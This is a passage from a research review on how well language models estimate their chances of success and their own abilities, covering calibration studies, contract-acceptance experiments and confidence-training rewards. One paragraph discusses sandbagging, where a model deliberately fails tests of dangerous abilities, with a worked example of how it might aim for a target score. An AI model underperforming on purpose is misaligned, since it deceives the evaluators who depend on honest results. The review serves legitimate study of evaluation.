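Confidence jumped back up when the reviewing copy saw a finished fix. Kaddour and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates at this stage averaged 77%, while its actual success rate was 22%. In one repair to a web browser, the copy that estimated beforehand gave a 45% chance of success, because success depended on the exact name of a setting, which it had no way to check. The copy that saw the finished fix judged the logic sound and gave 82%, but the fix failed.

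All three models had a lower AUROC after the work than before it, although the reviewers had more information. With 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible fix distracts the reviewers from how difficult the task was. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence.

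Seeing the result helped much more in *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models. Eight models from autumn 2026 each controlled a character in a simulated house. The 100 tasks ranged from simple gestures to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. Before starting, the model listed which of the task's requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that this list was exactly right. Afterwards it listed those it thought it had met, again with a probability. In about half the attempts the simulator interfered, for example by making the character drop what it was holding.

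| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
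| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Calibration improved in all eight models, though only slightly in GPT-6.1 Terra, which was the best calibrated before starting. AUROC rose in five of them. A likely reason the results differ from those for software repair is that the final scene often shows whether the character has done what the task required, whereas the reviewers in the software study could read the fix but could not run it.

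The AUROC figures in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues measured confidence in the model's judgement, so a model that correctly and confidently reports a failure gets full credit. Their tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, so a model can get a good AUROC just by being more confident about easy tasks, such as waving, than about hard ones, such as cleaning.

The models missed obvious evidence even when they could see the result. After the simulator made the character drop some bread, one model inferred from the character's empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the character was as hungry as before. Another model ate an aubergine and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress towards eating bread. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

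These mistakes also affected the models' forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and kept its forecast of the final outcome, its confidence in that forecast rose on average, but less than it did after real progress. When it changed its forecast after such a report, accuracy fell by 27 points on average.

Yang and colleagues then rescaled each model's stated confidence with a formula fitted to its results on other tasks. The ECE of forecasts made before starting a task fell to between 0.07 and 0.13. The formula never reverses the order of two estimates, so most of the calibration error came from the scale of the estimates. Forecasting training that only made a model more cautious would therefore probably improve its success predictions too.

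Improving how models rank tasks by their chance of success would be harder, and self-assessment may not be a single skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an AUROC of 0.72 when forecasting the outcome of a task, but only 0.53 when judging what its latest action had changed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, also suggests that the ability may be task-specific, which would limit how much forecasting training would help.

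Recognising success seems to depend partly on general ability. In a test in *Blind Spots*, a model read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and picked the one it thought most likely to have worked. Picking at random would be right 42% of the time, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would be right 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. On one task, only one of the 32 attempts had worked, but Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 as successes.

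### Accepting or declining a task

An overconfident agent can decide sensibly given its own estimates of success and still lose money. In the contract experiment described earlier, Barkan and colleagues let each model decline any of the nine coding jobs, and it gained or lost a dollar on each job it accepted.

If an agent's chance of success is *p*, its expected profit from accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 dollars. An agent that cares only about average profit should therefore accept when *p* is above 50%. Suppose a model estimates its chance at 70% when the true chance is 40%. Accepting is the right decision given that estimate, which implies an average gain of 40 cents, but the estimate is wrong and the model loses 20 cents on average.

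Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices had this structure. For each amount of money a model had made or lost so far, they looked for the stated probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions. At the cut-off, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which means that

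*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *w* is its profit so far and *u* is the value it places on each level of profit. From this equation the researchers worked out *u* for every model. More money was always worth more, as rationality requires, and all the models were risk-averse, which puts the cut-off above 50%.

When a model is risk-averse, a small change in confidence can change its decision. If losing a dollar counts for 1.5 times as much as gaining one, the cut-off is 60%, because 0.6 × 1 equals 0.4 × 1.5. The model in the example estimates its chance of success at 70%, so it accepts. If a few failures lower its estimate to 58%, it correctly declines, though it is still overconfident by 18 points.

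Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its average estimate of its chance of success only somewhat over the nine contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half of them, the ideal proportion, and its profits rose. Given the same sequences of contracts, GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed close to zero.

Claude's AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at identifying the jobs it could do. But half of the jobs were within its ability, so declining jobs at random would have left its expected profit at zero. The extra profit must have come from an existing ability to tell the jobs apart, which Claude had not been able to use because its estimates were too high. Model B in the first section shows how this works. It gave 90% to the 50 tasks it would complete and 70% to the 50 it would fail, so at a cut-off of 50% it would accept all 100 and earn nothing.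 Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would not make it better at telling the two groups apart, but it would then accept only the first 50 and earn $50.

The experiment probably overstates how well the models learn from failure. The instructions told them that failing an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful, so this is a weak test of JG's claim that a capable system would notice the problem by itself. Each model also had to write its estimate just before its decision, on the same line, which may partly explain why its decisions were consistent with its estimates.

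The jobs were also unusually easy to sort into ones a model could and couldn't do. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the set for two models released later. A model could therefore have done very well just by judging how hard a task was for models in general. But the models had to answer without reasoning first. A current model that could reason about its record might learn more from it.

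Better self-assessment would also make it harder to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Developers worry that models might do this on tests of dangerous abilities. A model aiming for 50% might try to answer half of the questions and fail the rest on purpose. If it gets only 70% of the first group right, it will score 35%. Barkan and colleagues think the models they tested would probably miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

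### Estimates of general ability

Models may instead underestimate how capable they are overall. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, tested the latest Claude and OpenAI models without the background instructions that usually tell a model its name. They correctly identified their model family, but not their version or size. Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from a much lower tier, gave similar estimates.

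Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model worked out where its training text ended and concluded that it must have been released after that date. That inference is reasonable, but a person who had just tested themselves on hard problems would surely also give some weight to their results.

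Variengien suspects that a model's view of its own abilities comes mainly from its training text, which describes earlier and weaker models. Developers then train the model on millions of attempts at very hard tasks, but it seems not to retain what those attempts showed about its ability. This would explain why the estimates are low and why very different models give similar ones.

Another possible reason is that a model needs information about an index's scale and other recent models' scores to predict its own score, and the newest scores appeared after its training text ended. It might estimate its abilities fairly well and still give the wrong number. Variengien describes the results as quick experiments, so they need repeating, preferably with questions such as "what share of these tasks could you complete?"

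*Strangers to Themselves* provides more systematic evidence on how well models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimate their own capabilities. One of its nine tests compares models' expected performance in different subjects with their actual performance.

| How the prediction was made | Correlation with the model's actual results |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction from a description of the test | 0.06 |
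| The model's own prediction after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Models mostly find the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the predictable variation was specific to one model, so a model needs little self-knowledge to rank its subjects well and mainly needs to know what models in general find difficult. The models showed almost no sign of knowing this from a description alone. These correlations measure only the order of the estimates, so they can't show whether the models rated themselves too high or too low overall.

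### How both errors can occur at once

In the household simulator, Claude Haiku 5.5 was overconfident about the outcome of specific tasks. Variengien, whose experiment also included the model, gives it as an example of recent models that underestimate their general capability. These errors aren't contradictory, because the two estimates can rest on different evidence, but no study has yet measured both in one model on the same kind of task.

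When a model assesses a specific task, it can usually find a plausible way to do it. Each step looks easy, and the model may not account for how the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 20-step task only 54% of the time. When a model assesses its general ability, it may rely on training text about AI models, most of which were weaker than it is.

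The choice of tests exaggerates models' overconfidence. Researchers prefer tasks that models often fail, because they learn little from tasks that every model completes. A model that correctly expects to succeed at 85% of everyday requests will look very overconfident on a benchmark where it succeeds 30% of the time, unless it notices that the benchmark is unusually hard. But this can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on tasks where it succeeded 73% of the time.

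Models can underestimate their knowledge as well as their general ability. As the previous section described, Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 claimed to know far fewer economic facts than it could identify. Because models err in both directions, training them to be more cautious in general could make some of their estimates worse. Suppose that a model overestimates its success on hard coding tasks but underestimates the share of all computer tasks it can do. If training lowered both estimates by 20 percentage points, the first might become more accurate, but the second would become less accurate.

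| | Actual success rate | Estimate before | Error before | Estimate after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding tasks (average of its estimates for each task) | 40% | 70% | +30 | 50% | +10 |
| All computer tasks (one general estimate) | 75% | 50% | −25 | 30% | −45 |

The cut removes two-thirds of the error in the models' success predictions but nearly doubles the error in their capability self-estimates. If forecasting training works mostly by making models more cautious, it could likewise improve the predictions and worsen the self-estimates. A user who relied on the self-estimates to decide what to delegate would then give the model even less work than before.

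To improve both estimates, training would have to teach the model to judge its chance of success at a specific task by how often similar attempts have succeeded, and its general ability by its own recent results more than by descriptions of older models. Learning to forecast might help, because forecasters also have to choose the right comparison, but only if the model has such results to consult. Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, and shifting both by the same amount could not correct this because the gap between them would stay the same.

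## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict its own accuracy?

Researchers can also train a model directly to predict how likely it is to be right. This should improve its self-judgement more easily than forecasting training does, because the model practises the same judgement that researchers later test. If direct training helps only on questions like those it covered, forecasting training is unlikely to do better on very different subjects.

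Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models in this way and examined what the models' confidence depended on. On questions close to the training material, confidence followed how likely the models were to be right. On more distant questions, it followed how strongly they favoured one answer, even if that answer was wrong.

### Training models on their own results

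Most of the ten models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in a four-option and a ten-option version, making five sets in all.

The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option and counted the right option's probability as the model's accuracy on that question. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% has an accuracy of 0.3, because it would choose that option in about 30% of attempts.

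They then trained a copy of each model to predict this figure from the question and its options, before giving any answer. They made small adjustments throughout the copy and added a probe to its last layer, which turned the copy's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. The training penalised the squared gap between the probe's number and the original model's accuracy. It used either about 10,000 academic questions, repeated eight times, or about 108,000 medical questions or sums, used once. Afterwards the copy could no longer answer questions, so it was used only to predict the original model's accuracy.

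The researchers tested the copies on topics they had kept out of training: computer science, history and philosophy for the academic questions; physiology, skin and eye medicine for the medical ones; and multiplication by a single digit for the sums. They chose topics on which the models did about as well as on the training questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain much of the results.

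Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. The correlation between these percentages and the models' accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy on the withheld topics was 0.73, and every model improved on every set.

The training may account for only part of the improvement, because the method of measuring confidence also changed. The first figure comes from numbers that the models wrote, and the second from a probe of their internal state. Untrained models often contain more information about their answers than their stated confidence reflects, as the probes on forecasters showed. The first test was also hard for chat models because the researchers left out the formatting that normally marks a user's request. A fairer comparison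 would train a probe on each model without changing the model.

### Being right and being consistent

To find out what the copies had learned, Yax and colleagues compared their confidence with two properties of the original model's answers. One was accuracy. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option. If a question has *M* options and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

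output consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ).

*H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. When the model is equally likely to choose any option, *H* is at its maximum, log *M*, and output consistency is 0. When the model always chooses the same option, *H* is 0 and output consistency is 1. The formula doesn't depend on which option is right.

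Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A, but the model gives B a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. *H* is then 0.030 + 0.138, or 0.168, and log 4 is 1.386. Output consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88, although the model's accuracy is 0.01. The table compares this case with three others.

| Probabilities for A (right), B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency | Accuracy the model should expect |
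|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the accuracy a model should predict for itself if it treats its own probabilities as correct. In the second row, the model gives B a 97% chance of being right and each of the other three options a 1% chance. Its accuracy will be 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if another option is right, so its expected accuracy is 0.97² + 3 × 0.01², or about 0.94. In general, the expected accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities. Like output consistency, this sum depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. With four options it is at least 0.25, so a model that relies on its own probabilities will never predict that it will do worse than chance.

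### Which signal the models followed

On the withheld medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, was close to this ideal of trusting its own beliefs. Its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right when it firmly chose the right answer, but often just as high when it firmly chose a wrong one. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

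On the withheld sums, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. It could therefore assign low confidence to many of the sums on which it would consistently give the same wrong answer.

This contrast held for most of the models. It might have occurred because arithmetic is special, or because the withheld sums were closer to the training material. The models had practised single-digit addition and harder multiplication, but none of the academic training questions were much like philosophy. To find out which explanation was right, Yax and colleagues tested every trained copy on all five sets. The table gives the correlation of each copy's confidence with its accuracy, minus the correlation of its confidence with its output consistency. A negative number means that confidence followed consistency more closely.

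| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Sums | +0.23 |
| Sums | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All sets | −0.13 |

Models trained on sums followed accuracy only on sums. Models trained on other subjects followed output consistency everywhere, including on sums, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. (The differences show which signal confidence followed more closely, but not how good the confidence was.)

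The researchers also used a separate model to measure how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence tended to match output consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

Early in training, the models' confidence came to follow how consistent their outputs were. After more training on the academic and medical questions, it matched their accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but it still followed consistency on the withheld topics. The models seem to have memorised which training questions they got wrong.

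A model's last layer is so close to the probabilities of its answers that a probe there might simply copy them. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through each model. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed output consistency on the academic and medical questions. On the sums, confidence lost almost all of its advantage in following accuracy. The models apparently contain some information about how consistent their answers will be well before they produce them.

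The success on sums may also reflect improved knowledge of arithmetic more than improved self-knowledge. A predictor can't know that a firm answer is wrong without some information about the right one. While practising on 108,000 sums, the copy may have become better at arithmetic than the original model and learned to spot the original's mistakes. This would fit the result from the middle layers, where the calculation may be unfinished. The paper doesn't test this possibility.

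### An inside view and an outside view

Yax and colleagues interpret the two signals as two forms of self-knowledge. In their view, a model that follows output consistency has first-person knowledge, because it uses a property of its own internal state. That property exists for any question, which would explain why the skill generalises. A model that follows accuracy has third-person knowledge, because it learns from its past results how well it does on certain topics, as an outside observer could. It can infer little from those results about how well it does on other topics.

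On this view, a model may need outside help to detect false beliefs that it holds firmly. It learned from text that contains falsehoods, and it may hold a false belief in the same way as a true one. The researchers compare this with a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

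Yax and colleagues suggest that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible. A system that can store *n* bits and uses *m* of them for knowledge has *n* − *m* left to describe the limits of all *n*. This informal argument rules out a complete description, but a model needs much less than that to give useful confidence estimates. It could improve many of its estimates by remembering one number per subject, such as the share of its chemistry answers that were right.

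Confidence that follows output consistency can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a familiar subject. It consistently favours one option on 60 of them and gets 48 right. Its answers to the other 40 are inconsistent, and it gets 10 right. From this record, it learns to state 80% confidence when its answers are consistent and 25% when they are not. In a new subject where only half of its consistent answers are right, 80% would be too high.

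| | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| Firm answers (stated confidence 80%) | 48 of 60 right | 30 of 60 right |
| Wavering answers (stated confidence 25%) | 10 of 40 right | 10 of 40 right |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.77 | 0.63 |

In the familiar subject the model is perfectly calibrated, although it can't distinguish its 12 firm errors from its 48 firm successes. In the new subject it can still partly separate right answers from wrong ones, but it is overconfident whenever it is firm. Good calibration therefore requires both a general sense of firmness and an accurate estimate of how often the model's firm answers are right in the subject at hand.

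These experiments tested only small models, which chose answers from a list without reasoning first. A larger model might check an answer by a second method, notice that the results disagree, and so catch an error it would otherwise have made confidently. Without a list of options, a model also has to judge how likely it is to give an answer it hasn't yet seen. The researchers suggest studying open-ended answers, reasoning and larger models next.

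### Predictors that fail in a new domain

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found less transfer than Yax and colleagues did. Kale trained probes on the internal states of five open models without changing the models themselves. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Before the model answered, one probe estimated whether its answer would be correct. Another probe estimated this after the model had answered, and it did better, with an average AUROC on factual questions of 0.756 compared with 0.696. Kale then trained a third predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the model's state before it answered. This predictor reached 0.731. Much of the information that the later probe used was therefore already present before the model began to answer.

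The new predictor also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks within a domain. With 500 training examples, it was better calibrated than an ordinary early probe in all five models. Its expected calibration error was 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for the probe.

Both kinds of predictor failed to transfer between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. Their average ECE was between 0.55 and 0.63, and increasing the number of examples from 25 to 500 did not steadily improve it. Kale had balanced the questions so that the models got between 35% and 65% of them right. Always predicting 50% would therefore have given an ECE of at most 0.15, which is much better than the predictors achieved.

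This result and the finding that output consistency generalises may both hold, because the two studies measured different things. Yax and colleagues used correlation, which stays the same if every confidence is 30 points too high, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) would be 30 points. Kale gives only ECE for transfer between domains, so the predictors may still have ranked some questions correctly. Anthropic's 2022 study found a similar pattern in a model trained only on trivia, which separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't but gave badly scaled probabilities.

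Yax and colleagues also trained the language models themselves, whereas Kale trained only small predictors. Yax and colleagues used many more questions and kept one format throughout, while Kale's format changed between domains, from short factual answers to yes/no questions and worked solutions. Both results are compatible with the example above, in which a model's ranking partly carries over to a new subject but its numerical estimates need examples from that subject.

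In Kale's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50 before it answered, no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. The models that Yax and colleagues trained had to judge themselves before answering. An open-ended forecaster can state its confidence after it has reasoned and chosen an answer, so it may have more to learn from.

### What calibration training changes in people

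Calibration training in people has also changed the general level of confidence more easily than the ability to tell hard questions from easy ones. In the best-known experiment, published by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1980, some volunteers completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. After each session, they received a personal report on their calibration and discussed it for five to ten minutes. Stone and Opel report that the training clearly improved calibration, mostly after the first session, but didn't improve discrimination. The improvement carried over to some related tasks but not to others.

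Other early experiments found partial transfer. Babadimas and colleagues describe a 1961 study in which training on several tasks improved calibration on an untrained task, but by less than on the trained ones. In a 1999 study, training with general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories, but their calibration and discrimination scores didn't improve.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their trained volunteers between three months and a year later. They compared the volunteers with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more people. These resembled the training questions, so the experiment tested whether the effects of training lasted but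 not whether they transferred to other kinds of questions.

The untrained group's average confidence was about six points too high. The trained group's was slightly too low, and the researchers' was about seven points too low, apparently because they had tried so hard not to be overconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also measured how much each group's confidence rose between hard and easy questions. They divided this rise by the rise in accuracy, so a score of 1 would mean that confidence rose as much as accuracy. The trained group scored 0.30, meaning that their confidence rose by only three points when their accuracy rose by ten. The untrained group scored 0.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did better, at 0.60, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that they didn't know how the researchers had managed it.

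The trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that this may have been luck. Because people's confidence changes too little with difficulty, each group has one level of difficulty at which its average confidence happens to be right. For the trained group, this was a test with about 63% correct answers, close to the 67% the group actually scored. For the untrained group, it was about 78%, so that group might have looked better calibrated on an easier test.

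Less intensive training has had mixed results. The short app-based training described in the first section modestly improved students' football forecasts. But in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) gave people feedback on their performance in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, and found that it did not improve their calibration.

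One older result suggests that people use the same kind of judgement to forecast events as to answer factual questions. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research programme that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked on, describes three experiments in which people predicted elections, sports results and other events of the following month. Their confidence followed almost exactly the same pattern as it did on factual questions of similar difficulty. However, the experiments didn't test whether training on one task improved the other.

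### What practice on events could teach

No study has tested a model trained to forecast events on other subjects to see whether its confidence follows its accuracy or the consistency of its outputs. We can only infer an answer from the experiments above. They suggest that forecasting training could teach a model several general habits, but would not teach it how well it does in subjects the training never covered.

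The simplest habit a model can learn is to use a percentage to mean how likely something is. Before training, the models used by Yax and colleagues gave percentages that were almost unrelated to their accuracy. In forecasting training, a model loses reward if it says 90% when 60% would have been right, so the training favours using the whole scale consistently. This habit does not depend on the subject of the question.

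Forecasting training could also lower a model's average confidence, as feedback did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers. This is probably the change that would transfer most easily to the model's judgement of its own knowledge and abilities, but it would not help with the underestimates described in the previous section.

The most valuable general skill for a model to learn would be judging how consistent its own answers are. OpenForecaster received a separate reward for each of its eight attempts at a question. If those attempts name five different people, most of those names must be wrong, so low confidence usually gets a higher reward. High confidence is rewarded more often when all eight attempts name the same person. A model that can detect how strongly it favours an answer would therefore get more reward by basing its confidence on that, and it could use the same skill on a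 chemistry question.

However, rewarding right answers may weaken the signal, because it pushes a model towards always giving its most likely answer. After enough training, a model might name the same candidate every time whether that candidate has a 60% or a 95% chance of winning, so the consistency of its outputs would no longer distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% one. Yax and colleagues avoided this problem by training the copies only to predict accuracy and taking the answers from the unchanged originals.

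In the earlier study of Eternis-Forecaster, the model's confidence hardly changed when more randomness made its answers less consistent, which seems to count against this skill. But its confidence might still have followed its underlying probabilities, because the randomness setting changes how a program picks words from those probabilities, and the model has no access to the setting. It would be more informative to keep the setting fixed and compare the model's confidence on questions it answers consistently with its confidence on questions where its answers vary.

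Yes/no forecasting gives less practice at this skill, because the model doesn't choose an answer of its own.

A forecaster could also learn to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This habit would improve a model's predictions of its own success only if the model knew how often it succeeds at similar tasks.

Forecasting training gives a model feedback on its successes and failures, but only at forecasting. For example, the rewards could teach OpenForecaster to expect many errors on open-ended questions about the news. If the results of Yax and colleagues also hold for forecasters, this knowledge will apply mainly to news questions and similar ones. The model would learn how often its confident answers about prime ministers are right, but it might be right much more or much less often when it is equally confident about chemistry.

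OpenForecaster's better calibration on unrelated benchmarks would then come mainly from lower confidence, and perhaps also from estimating how consistent its answers are. It would still be overconfident when it consistently gave the same wrong answer.

Success prediction would probably gain less, because a model can consistently fail at a task, just as it can consistently choose a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-9B consistently failed one of the command-line tasks described earlier. Sensing how strongly it favoured a plan might not have helped it predict those failures, since the plan could have seemed equally good every time. Results from similar tasks, which a model gets by attempting them, would have helped.

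## Which training signals improve self-assessment directly?

Language models become better judges of their own answers when training rewards them for stating their confidence honestly, and some of the improvement carries over to new subjects. The copies that Yax and colleagues trained could only predict accuracy, whereas Chandak and colleagues trained one model both to make forecasts and to state its confidence in them. Other researchers do the same with questions that have settled answers or with tasks that the model attempts. Depending on the method, the model predicts whether one answer is right, whether it can solve a question at all, or whether a long task will succeed. The methods also differ in when the model makes the prediction and what the prediction is checked against.

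### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses its uncertainty and then states a confidence *q*. It earns

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Chandak and colleagues started from the same formula, which pays best when the model gives its likeliest answer and the true chance that it is right.

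The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark where the model has to combine facts from two of the paragraphs it receives. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to notice that evidence was missing. In a separate run they used 15,000 maths problems, and in both runs they compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers.

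| Training and test questions | ECE: untrained | ECE: ordinary | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Maths, tested on five other sets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

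RLCR improved calibration and discrimination on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and it lowered accuracy on the familiar ones by less than one percentage point. Calibration was still much worse on the unfamiliar questions, where the model often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written discussion of uncertainty. On the six unfamiliar sets, prompting the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without the discussion.

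OpenForecaster's better calibration on SimpleQA and GPQA could have come from training on world events or from the reward. Damani and colleagues used no forecasting questions in training, yet saw calibration improve on average across a group of unfamiliar benchmarks that included these two. So a reward for honest confidence can produce this kind of transfer without forecasting. We don't yet know whether training on events would work better, because the two studies used different models. The HotpotQA run gives forecasting some support, because judging whether a few paragraphs contain enough evidence is much like forecasting from news articles, and practice at it helped on questions that the model had to answer from memory.

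### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a model that declines to answer whenever its chance of being right is below a threshold set by the user.

The first method put the threshold *t* in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. This failed in early experiments, where the model declined to answer more often overall but did so at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold.

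Next, they had the model state a confidence and counted it as declining to answer whenever that confidence was below the threshold. They rescaled the points and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average is 2*qy* − *q*², which is RLCR's formula in another form. Aiming for honest probabilities and aiming for sensible refusals therefore lead to the same reward, so any difference between the two studies' results must come from something else, such as the model or the training questions.

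They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems. On a set of very hard maths problems, its calibration error fell from 0.63 to 0.18 and its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. They then tested it on SimpleQA without further training. There its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although it answered only about 6% of the questions correctly. (They used a smoothed version of ECE.)

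Wu and colleagues describe the SimpleQA error as on a par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025. It is close to Gemini's 0.45 but higher than Grok-4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10. The trained model was still very overconfident. Its Brier score was 0.34, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated 6% confidence would have scored about 0.055. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of transfer, because a general drop in confidence could not have produced it.

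Their third method took confidence from the critic, a separate network that some kinds of reinforcement learning use to estimate how much reward an attempt will earn. When only right answers earn reward, the critic estimates the chance of being right. This method had the lowest calibration error on the hard maths problems (0.06). On SimpleQA its calibration error was 0.67, much worse than for stated confidence, but its AUROC was slightly better (0.73). Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model showed the same mismatch between calibration and AUROC on arithmetic.

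### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of solving a question before attempting it, and it can judge its answer afterwards. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these are different predictions and need different ground truths.

Their model outputs one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. If it gets a question right in six of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 75% in all eight. The target for the second is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the two wrong ones. The reward penalizes the squared gap between each confidence and its target, and adds a point for a right answer.

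The confidence a model states at the start of each attempt is hard to train. GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same question, and if all eight attempts begin with "70%", they get the same reward for that estimate. The researchers therefore rewarded only this first confidence for the first 400 of 500 training steps in their smaller model, until its estimates varied enough to learn from.

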